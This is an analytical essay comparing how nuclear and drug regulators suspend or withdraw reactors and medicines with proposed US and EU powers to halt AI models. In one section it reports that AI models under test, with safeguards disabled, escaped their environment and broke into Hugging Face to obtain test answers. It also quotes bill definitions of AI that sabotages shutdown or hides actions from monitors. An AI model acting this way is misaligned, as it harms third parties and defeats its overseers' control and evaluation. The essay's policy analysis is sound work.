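The NRC acted much faster at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. According to NRC *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency's regional office received a tip on March 24, 1987, that control room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later, the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling and had to stay that way.

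Investigators had used that week to check the tip. The NRC staff's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* describes operators who slept, played video games, read unrelated material or left the control room area unattended. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports testimony that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators once dozed at the same time.

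The order required Philadelphia Electric to keep both reactors cold and write a comprehensive plan for safe operation before it could propose restarting either one. The NRC accepted the plan in October 1988. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant reopen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, which reported that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties.

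Even then, the NRC let the plant restart only in stages. It changed the order on April 26 so that Unit 2 could start up, just under 25 months after the shutdown. It cleared the unit for full power only in July, as the NRC's *Peach Bottom Unit 2 Authorized to Proceed to 100% Power* (1989) records. On October 5 the NRC ended the order's remaining requirements, while Unit 3 was still being refueled.

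Congress's audit office, the GAO, found the NRC's actions reasonable in *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), but reported that the agency had no criteria for what it or the owner had to do before a restart. Philadelphia Electric's position was therefore similar to Anthropic's in June 2026, except that Philadelphia Electric had an accepted plan to work from.

The NRC does not always close a plant when staff sleep on duty. Security guards at Peach Bottom were later caught napping, and in February 2008 the NRC issued a finding against the new owner, Exelon, but did not shut the plant down or fine the company. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, notes that in 1987 managers had known about the sleeping and tolerated it. The NRC had stopped trusting the people in charge, and new equipment could not restore that trust. Management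 was also the last issue left at Three Mile Island. A regulator of AI developers might likewise find that its main worry is the company rather than any particular model.

### Davis-Besse

In its best-known case of the 2000s, the NRC considered ordering a reactor to shut down but never issued the order. In 2001 it learned that metal nozzles on top of some reactors were cracking, and it asked the owners of vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until the reactor shut down for refueling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then shelved it and agreed to let the reactor run until February 16, 2002.

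In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's leaders disputed this.

The reactor was already off when the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter recording FirstEnergy's commitments, including a promise not to restart without approval. A special NRC oversight panel then worked through a restart checklist. The agency by then had a written procedure for such reviews, which it had lacked at Peach Bottom. FirstEnergy replaced the lid, but it also had to show that its managers would no longer put production ahead of safety. The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004, just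 over two years after the shutdown, and required yearly independent assessments for the next five years.

Davis-Besse shows that a regulator with clear legal power can still hesitate to use it when a shutdown is expensive and the danger is only suspected. The inspection that would have confirmed or ruled out the danger also required shutting down the reactor.

### Why the NRC suspends instead of revoking

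Neither the NRC nor its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, is known to have revoked a commercial power reactor's operating license over safety, though the NRC does not seem to publish a count that would confirm this. It has revoked smaller licenses, such as those of firms that use radioactive sources to X-ray pipes and welds. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the agency took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, including those against individuals and companies without licenses, so it penalizes people and companies fairly often without revoking a license.

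Suspension is enough for the NRC's purposes. It stops the reactor, and the owner has a strong reason to fix the problem because a working plant is worth a lot of money. Revocation would remove that incentive. It would also end the license that makes the owner responsible for the radioactive building and the used fuel, which someone has to guard and cool for years. An AI regulator would face a milder version of this problem. If a developer loses its license, someone still has to keep its weights from being stolen, so the developer's duty to protect them should continue.

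### How far the comparison holds

The NRC can rely on suspension because it knows exactly what each license covers. Three Mile Island Unit 1's license covered one reactor, at one site ten miles from Harrisburg, limited to 2,535 megawatts of heat. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, and nobody can move or copy one quickly.

The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, whom its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes as its "essential eyes and ears". In March 2026 the NRC (2026) kept that minimum but cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, citing the industry's good record. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly studied the combined safety effect of this change and its many other rule changes.

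Inspectors are better at confirming that a plant is off than at finding out what is wrong with it. The NRC learned about the sleeping operators from a tip, and its inspectors at Davis-Besse missed years of corrosion. Similarly, officials placed inside an AI company could easily check that a service was down, but they might miss a dangerous ability that the developer's own staff had overlooked.

A large data center resembles a reactor in the ways that matter for enforcement. It has a known address, uses a huge amount of power and is hard to hide. Officials could visit to check whether the machines were running. A hosted model is even quicker to stop than a reactor, as Fable's shutdown showed.

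But a model license would cover the model, not the data center. Closing a data center would not stop the developer from running a copy of the model in another state or country, and it could shut down many other customers' software. An order therefore has to bind the company wherever it runs the model, and inspectors would need access to the company's records and systems as well as its buildings.

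Unlike a reactor, downloaded weights are easy to copy and store. Control over large data centers could still limit who trains the next frontier model or serves an existing one to millions of people, but it would not stop somebody from running a small open-weight model on a home computer.

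## How the Food and Drug Administration withdraws drugs already in use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines before companies can sell them in the United States, but it often learns about a danger only after patients have taken millions of doses. Its problem is more like recalling downloaded AI models than the NRC's is, because drugs, unlike reactors, are spread among many users. The FDA can end a company's right to sell a drug, but it usually can't order the company to collect what it has already sold.

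### From a new label to an immediate suspension

The FDA's mildest measure is a change to the drug's label, such as a new warning or a shorter list of approved uses. Doctors may still prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has not approved, so a label works mainly by informing them. A stricter measure is restricted distribution. Since 2007 the agency has had broad power to let only certified doctors and pharmacies handle a risky drug, or to require patients to take regular tests. Thalidomide caused limb deformities in more than 10,000 children abroad, according to DePeau-Wilson's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, but it has been sold in the United States under such controls since 1998. Anthropic's list of vetted organizations for Mythos 5 was a similar arrangement.

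If that isn't enough, the FDA asks the company to stop selling. It prefers an informal request because forcing a drug off the market can take months or years (WBUR, 2025). Companies have good reasons to agree, since injured patients may sue them and they will want the FDA to approve their next drug.

Section 355(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code governs formal withdrawal. The Social Security Administration's text of *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the main federal drug law, lists grounds that include evidence that a drug is unsafe, a lack of substantial evidence that it works, and an untrue statement of a material fact in the application. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* requires the FDA to first notify the company and offer it a hearing. The company can normally keep selling the drug during the case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025).

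Section 355(e) also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend a drug's approval immediately if the secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", with an expedited hearing for the company afterward. Congress did not let the secretary delegate this decision. Vaccines, gene therapies and other biologics (medicines made from living things) come under a different law, and the FDA has delegated the power to suspend their licenses to the director of its biologics center.

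### Which products the FDA can recall

The FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2025* (2025) defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to violate the law. Correction includes repairing or relabeling a product where it is, so a recalled product doesn't always go back to its maker. The FDA can order recalls of adulterated food, medical devices, tobacco, controlled substances, biologics and human tissue products, and it can impose specific recall requirements for some infant formulas and for electronics that emit radiation. For most ordinary drugs, the FDA has to ask the company for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can go to court to have the product seized or further sales banned.

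Congress has expanded the FDA's power to order recalls one product category at a time. In 2010, the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* listed only infant formula, medical devices, human tissue and tobacco. Congress added most other foods in 2011, and the provision, reproduced in GovInfo's *Mandatory recall authority*, requires the FDA to seek a voluntary recall first. Congress added controlled substances in 2018. RAPS, a regulatory affairs society, reported on a bill from Representative Rosa DeLauro that followed the FDA's dispute with Hyland's, a maker of teething tablets. The bill would have covered drugs in general, but it did not become law.

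The manual also covers recalled products that other firms have resold or used to make something else, a problem that AI regulators would face too. A wholesaler that passes a recalled product on unchanged notifies its own customers, which the FDA calls a sub-recall. But a manufacturer that has used the product as an ingredient has made a new product, which may need its own recall. By that logic, recalling an AI model would not automatically recall models derived from it or other firms' software that contains it.

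### Phenformin and the meaning of "imminent"

Phenformin, a pill for adults with diabetes, was the only drug removed under the imminent-hazard power, according to the James Lind Library's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*. That program, a large clinical trial, stopped giving patients phenformin in 1971 because of ill effects. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking it off the market because it could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it.

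The Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned for an immediate suspension on April 22, 1977. The FDA opened ordinary withdrawal proceedings two weeks later, with hearings due to start in October. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, suspended the drug on July 25 without waiting for the hearings.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep phenformin on the market. In a *Memorandum and Order* (1977), District Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension and reviewed the estimates behind it. FDA staff estimated that lactic acidosis was killing between 4 and 60 phenformin users a month. Ordinary withdrawal would take another 6 to 12 months, so waiting could lead to between 10 and 700 deaths.

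The plaintiffs argued that a danger known for years could not be imminent. Corcoran held that a danger is imminent if there is a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" before the ordinary process can finish, even if there is no crisis. He accepted an estimate whose upper end was 70 times its lower end, and he did not require Califano to settle the disagreement among doctors.

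Califano had also considered how a sudden removal would affect current patients, whether they had other treatments, whether milder measures would work, and whether the FDA was likely to withdraw the drug eventually. He gave companies 90 days to end general sales and arranged a limited supply for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The doctors and patients objected that the law allowed only an immediate and complete suspension. Corcoran disagreed, so even an emergency order can include time for patients to switch treatments.

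### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx on September 30, 2004, without an order from the FDA. Nearly four years earlier, Merck's VIGOR trial had found heart attacks in 0.4% of people taking Vioxx and 0.1% of people taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. In April 2002, the FDA approved a label describing the result, and sales continued. Merck stopped selling Vioxx after another of its trials found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo.

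David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, first estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, using risks calculated from the medical records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. He then applied the higher risks found in Merck's own trials to use of the drug across the United States. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, he and his colleagues put the national total at 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

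These numbers are extrapolations, and they depend heavily on whose risk figures one uses. Nobody can identify which heart attack patients Vioxx harmed. But Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months, so the higher range works out to roughly 1,400 to 2,200 cases a month, and even the lower estimate implies hundreds. A label change was a very weak response to a risk of that size.

### Avastin, Makena and the 2022 reform

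Vioxx worked as a painkiller but harmed too many people. The FDA has more trouble removing a drug that doesn't work, particularly after an accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do better.

The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, after a trial in which it delayed the cancer's growth by about five and a half months. Later trials found a delay of only one to three months and no evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 against keeping the breast cancer approval in July 2010, and the agency proposed withdrawing it that December. Genentech, the drug's maker, demanded a hearing, which took place in June 2011. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval on November 18, 2011. Avastin stayed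 on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer.

Makena took much longer to withdraw. The FDA approved it in 2011 to prevent premature births, because a trial had found fewer deliveries before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial was nearly four times larger. Its results, announced in March 2019, showed neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies (FDA, *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*). An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The agency's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the FDA did not hold the hearing until October 2022. It withdrew Makena and its generic versions on April 6, 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

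A failed trial doesn't end a withdrawal case, because the company can argue that researchers studied the wrong patients. Makena's two trials had enrolled quite different groups of women, so FDA statisticians had to check whether that explained the conflicting results, and they found that it didn't. Makena was also the only approved treatment for its purpose, which made withdrawal harder to defend to patients and doctors.

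Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late to apply to Makena. A company facing withdrawal of an accelerated approval now gets an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal instead of a trial-like hearing. It can also request an advisory committee if none has yet considered the issue. The public can comment. The FDA can also require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, so that its results come sooner.

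The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months, from the proposal in July 2023 to the final decision in February 2024. That was much faster than the 30 months it took for Makena, but Pepaxto was an easy test because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

### Ixchiq and Elevidys

In the summer of 2025, the FDA used its faster powers twice. Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, and some people who received it developed an illness very similar to chikungunya.

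The timeline in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909* (2025), a memo by Vinayak Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics center, begins on April 16, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) presented six serious US cases. On May 9 the FDA and CDC recommended pausing the vaccine's use in people aged 60 and over. On August 6 the FDA lifted the pause and approved a stronger warning. Nine days later its staff searched the national database of vaccine injury reports again and found four new serious cases, including a 55-year-old with symptoms of meningitis or encephalitis. On August 21 they asked the maker, Valneva, whether it would voluntarily stop distribution. Valneva did not indicate that it would, and Prasad suspended the license the next day.

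By then the database held 32 serious cases worldwide, with 21 hospitalizations and 3 deaths, out of roughly 51,000 doses. Prasad attributed one death to the vaccine with high certainty because tests had found the vaccine strain of the virus in the patient. The rate of reported serious cases was one per 738 doses in people 65 and over and one per 4,708 in younger adults.

Prasad's case was strongest for older people. For younger people, he relied on an FDA comparison that assumed 485 serious reactions per 100,000 doses, although the reports he cited for adults under 65 come to only about 21. That figure is probably too low, because doctors don't report every reaction. In the same comparison, the FDA estimated that the vaccine would prevent 41 hospitalizations per 100,000 younger people on a six-month trip to an outbreak area. That is more than 21 but less than a tenth of 485, so the choice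 of reaction rate determines whether the vaccine appears to do more good than harm. European regulators had announced in July that they would lift their own restriction on its use in older people.

In its letter to Valneva, the FDA (2025) banned further shipments and told the company to notify distributors that had received doses in the previous 60 days, but did not order them to return the doses. Valneva contested the suspension, but in January 2026 the FDA also blocked its clinical research in the United States while it investigated another case abroad. Valneva (2026) then gave up the license. The FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) revoked it on January 29 and released the company from required studies that might have settled the dispute, including a trial that would have monitored at least 10,000 vaccinated people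 for these reactions.

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and in June 2025 the maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying it for such patients. A third person died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused because, it said, the data showed "no new or changed safety signals" in patients who could still walk (Myshko, 2025, *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No*).

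On July 21, three days after refusing the FDA's request, Sarepta announced that it would pause shipments from July 22, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request* (2025). The FDA had already halted several of Sarepta's trials and revoked a designation for its gene therapy technology, and the company's stock had been falling for weeks. After investigators concluded that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the drug, the FDA recommended resuming shipments for boys who could walk. Sarepta had done so by July 30, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

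In November the FDA (2025) kept Elevidys available to patients who can walk but added a boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind. It withdrew approval for everyone else and ordered a study of 200 patients. These changes couldn't help people who had already been treated, because Elevidys is a single infusion that delivers a gene into the body and can't be undone.

### How long withdrawals take

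The delays in these cases range from three months to four years, but choosing the starting dates involves some judgment. Counting phenformin's delay from 1971, when the diabetes trial stopped using the drug, would add more than five years.

| Product | Clear warning | Removal | Delay | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Advisory vote, October 1976 | October 1977 | 12 months | Secretary suspended approval |
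| Vioxx | VIGOR trial published, November 2000 | September 2004 | 3 years 10 months | Merck withdrew it |
| Avastin for breast cancer | Advisory vote, July 2010 | November 2011 | 16 months | FDA revoked approval after a hearing |
| Makena | Failed trial, March 2019 | April 2023 | 4 years 1 month | FDA withdrew approval after a hearing |
| Elevidys, patients unable to walk | First death reported, March 2025 | June 2025 | 3 months | Sarepta stopped supply |
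| Ixchiq | CDC presentation, April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months | FDA suspended the license |

Larger studies also find long delays. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal anywhere in the world, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reporting a reaction sooner did not shorten the time from report to withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. In 47% of cases, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the withdrawal, and the delay had not shortened in 60 years. Both studies include only withdrawn drugs, so they miss dangerous drugs still on sale. They also measure the delay from the first report, which is often too weak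 to justify action.

For accelerated approvals, the usual measure is the time from approval to withdrawal, which includes the years spent waiting for the confirmatory trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* counted 166 cancer uses approved this way from 1992 to 2022. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn 30 of them by August 2024, after a median of 3.8 years. Withdrawals used to take far longer. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a median of 9.7 years across all diseases for withdrawn drugs that the FDA had approved between 2002 and 2011.

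The FDA tends to act faster against dangerous drugs than against ineffective ones. DePeau-Wilson contrasts two decongestants. In 2000, after researchers linked phenylpropanolamine to strokes, the agency quickly asked companies to stop using it. Oral phenylephrine became the main ingredient in many cold medicines after a 2005 law moved pseudoephedrine, another decongestant, behind the pharmacy counter. Customers soon told pharmacists that the new pills didn't work as well as the old ones. Two researchers petitioned the FDA about phenylephrine in 2007, but the agency didn't propose removing it until November 2024.

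### What an "FDA for AI" would lack

White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett called in 2026 for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models, but the administration later backed away from the idea. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter article opposed to such licensing, argued that the June order against Anthropic was worse than licensing. It compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why. A comment appended to the article described the order as the FDA's recall power without its approval process.

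The comment is right about the missing approval process, but "recall" is the wrong word. The order looked much more like the suspension of Ixchiq, which also took effect within hours. In Ixchiq's case, though, Valneva received a letter listing the cases and the legal ground, and the public got a 13-page memo with enough numbers for outsiders to find fault with them.

Prasad could produce those numbers because doctors, patients and companies report suspected reactions to the FDA, which can divide them by the doses given. Companies also agree with the FDA in advance on what a confirmatory trial will measure, so the agency had a set standard for judging that Makena had failed. AI regulators mostly have neither a reporting system nor agreed measures. Tests can show that a model writes working attack code, but there is no agreed score at which it must come off the market. The FRONTIER Act would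 at least require large developers to report serious incidents.

For a hosted model, the developer's logs could in principle be better evidence than the FDA's database, since they can record every use and not just the ones a doctor thought worth reporting. But harm is harder to trace to a model than to a drug. A lab test identified the vaccine strain in Ixchiq patients, but an investigator who finds malicious code on a hospital's computers may be unable to tell which model, if any, wrote it.

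Califano's method for phenformin was to multiply the expected deaths per month by the months a hearing would take. This method also works badly for a disaster that has never happened. Officials could estimate the length of the hearing, but the monthly risk of, say, a model helping someone release a pathogen would be mostly guesswork, and a range much wider than Califano's would be of little use.

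Drugs left in circulation after an FDA withdrawal eventually run out. When the agency withdrew Makena, it acknowledged that doctors might keep using what was already in their offices, but that supply was limited and would expire. A copy of a model's weights never runs out, and its owner can make more. Better models may overtake it, but it will keep the capabilities it had on the day of the withdrawal order.

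Unlike open-weight models, most dangerous drugs also require a doctor's prescription, and doctors often react to a drug's problems before the FDA does. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* followed patients with cancers for which the FDA had granted accelerated approvals that were later withdrawn. Those drugs made up 35.5% of new treatments before the disappointing trial results were published, and 15.7% between publication and withdrawal.

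The most important difference between drugs and AI models is that a dangerous drug usually hurts the person taking it, who will normally want to stop after learning of the danger. Someone using a model to break into other people's computers has no such reason to give it up, and an official announcement that the model is unusually good at hacking may even attract new users. This hardly matters for a hosted model, because the developer can cut everyone off at once. For downloaded weights, a public withdrawal would work best on the people least likely to misuse them.

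## Deciding when to act and how far to go

Officials who want to stop a dangerous model have to detect the danger, assess it, choose a measure and say what would end the measure. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable, it published neither an assessment nor the conditions for lifting the order. The two House bills and the EU's AI Act set out more of the process. They differ most over whether officials can act on a forecast of harm or have to wait for an incident.

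### How officials find out

Officials will usually depend on the developer to tell them about a danger, because the developer runs the tests and holds the logs. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the independent verifiers that assess the largest developers would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

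*Congress moves at tech pace*, a mostly favorable essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog, points out several gaps in this system. Only about five companies are large enough to need a verifier. Nobody would have to pass other companies' incident reports to the Secretary, and the Secretary wouldn't have to act on them. Officials would have no subpoena power, so they would learn only what developers told them.

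The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security subpoena witnesses and documents, but it would give companies 15 days to report an incident.

### Three triggers

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

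- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Secretary could act before any of this had happened. The bill sets no minimum probability either, and the word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because a *risk* can be present today even if the harm is two years away. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran asked whether serious harm was likely before the ordinary process could finish. The bill contains no such test. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before anyone had prepared a technical assessment.

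The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside red-teaming (attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws) or other structured testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of this bill lists four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
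- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of these requires any damage. If a model hid a single action from a monitoring program, DHS could in principle order the company to respond, though the response would have to be proportionate. If testers discovered that a model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, Commerce could suspend the model the same day under the FRONTIER Act. DHS would probably have to wait until someone used the model that way and people died, unless the model had also resisted control or hidden something.

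The European Commission can investigate a model before any incident occurs. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request a provider's documentation, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 3, systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, if the harm comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely.

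Article 93 then lets the Commission request measures. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the three articles as powers designed to escalate in sequence, with recall as the most extreme step, but the wording of Article 93 is looser. In the European Commission's text, a request for risk mitigation requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission ask for a recall with less evidence than it needs to ask for a better safeguard. EU courts would probably still expect a proportionate response.

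The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider of one of the most advanced models commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by changing their behavior. This process could work well for a weak safeguard that takes months to fix, but it is poorly suited to a danger that might cause harm tomorrow. Christoph also says that the Commission unit overseeing these models is small and that outside experts qualified to test them are scarce.

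### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A recent incident shows how much these definitions matter. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach.

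OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with some safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

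The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to this breach. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. An order against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did offer to customers, would have had a better chance than one against the prototype.

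Lieu and Moran are unlikely to have written the bill's testing exclusion with this incident in mind. The text on Lieu's website carries a July 13 timestamp, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's article nonetheless calls the incident "the breach behind the bill", and the sponsors did introduce the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. They could fix the exclusion by limiting it to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

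The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better because it covers a developer's internal use of a model and lists both cyberattacks and evading control. The size of the harm would be the obstacle, because no public evidence suggests that the breach caused close to $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have had to argue that the same models could do much worse next time. That argument is plausible for models that can break into a major technology company without human direction, but it would have been weaker against the prototype once OpenAI had deactivated it.

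For the first five days, though, the Secretary could not have issued an order under either bill, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose models they were. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would make every escape from a test environment reportable within 72 hours. That might have shortened the delay, depending on when OpenAI realized what had happened.

The EU's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Even with those powers, the Commission could have achieved little by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a prototype that was never on the market.

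### The ladder of measures

Officials who decide to act have much milder options than shutting a model down. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out a range of them in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The options run from limits on particular users to removing the model from the market. Borrowing from cybersecurity teams, which plan in advance how to contain a break-in, they proposed that AI developers prepare similar plans for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They wrote for developers that control access to their models, and said the restrictions would be largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

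The title of the AI Kill Switch Act's main section refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". This use of the paper's term suggests that the drafters knew the paper.

| Measure | What the developer does | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Cuts off particular users or patterns of use | A few identifiable people are misusing the model | They can open new accounts |
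| Throttle | Limits how much or how fast people can use the model | The danger depends on volume, as with distillation | A few requests may be enough to cause harm |
| Disable a capability | Turns off a tool or blocks a type of request | One ability causes most of the danger | People find ways around the block, and it catches harmless requests |
| Restrict users | Serves only an approved list | The model is useful to defenders but risky in general use | Vetting can fail, and everyone else loses access |
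| Shut down | Stops the model for everyone | The model itself is out of control, or nobody knows which ability is dangerous | Every legitimate user loses it |

The right measure depends on the cause of the danger as well as its size. Blocking accounts is useless if the model is misbehaving on its own, as happened at Hugging Face. Shutting down a model because of one criminal customer also cuts off all the customers who did nothing wrong.

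Some companies already sell controls of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product also blocks the credentials an agent needs to keep working.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and make its restrictions conditional on safeguards. For example, the Secretary could ban public use of a model for coding unless a specified classifier was running, so the developer would know exactly what it had to do to restore that use.

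*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of AI systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". But the bill itself would only require companies to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Throttling and disabling a capability appear only in the graduated framework, which DHS would have to consider requiring. If DHS decided against it, a company could comply without any option between blocking accounts and turning everything off.

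That framework would apply when there was a "credible risk" of a covered incident, so companies might have to prepare for a predicted danger even though DHS could not order them to act on one.

### When a suspension is worth its cost

A full suspension makes sense when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. Suppose a suspension costs the developer and its users $20 million a day, and the harm it prevents would cost $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage. Each day of suspension then avoids more than it costs only if the chance of the harm happening that day would otherwise be above 2%, since 2% of $1 billion is $20 million.

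A 2% daily chance is very high, because it amounts to about a 60% chance of the harm happening within 45 days, the longest a provisional order could last. A risk of $1 billion in property damage would therefore rarely justify switching off a widely used model. The bill would require the verifiers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the Secretary would only have to find that the risk was foreseeable and material, and a daily chance far below 2% could meet that test.

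The break-even chance falls sharply as the number of possible deaths rises. Suppose officials value preventing one death at $10 million, a round number close to those US agencies have used. Fifty deaths then count as $500 million, and the break-even chance is 4% a day. It is 0.2% for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 500,000 for a pandemic that kills a million people. Nobody can estimate a daily chance that small with any confidence, so for the worst disasters the calculation mostly shows that officials can't wait for good evidence.

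Uncertainty about *p* also favors acting, at least briefly. Suppose three estimates of the daily chance of a $1 billion harm seem equally likely to be right: 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Expected losses depend on their average, 3.7%, which is above the 2% break-even point, so a 30-day suspension would save an expected $510 million after costs. An official who relied on the middle estimate would leave the model running. If three days of testing could show which estimate was right, officials could suspend the model during the tests and extend the suspension only if the answer was 10%, which would save an expected $771 million. The larger saving is a strong argument for short orders and quick testing.

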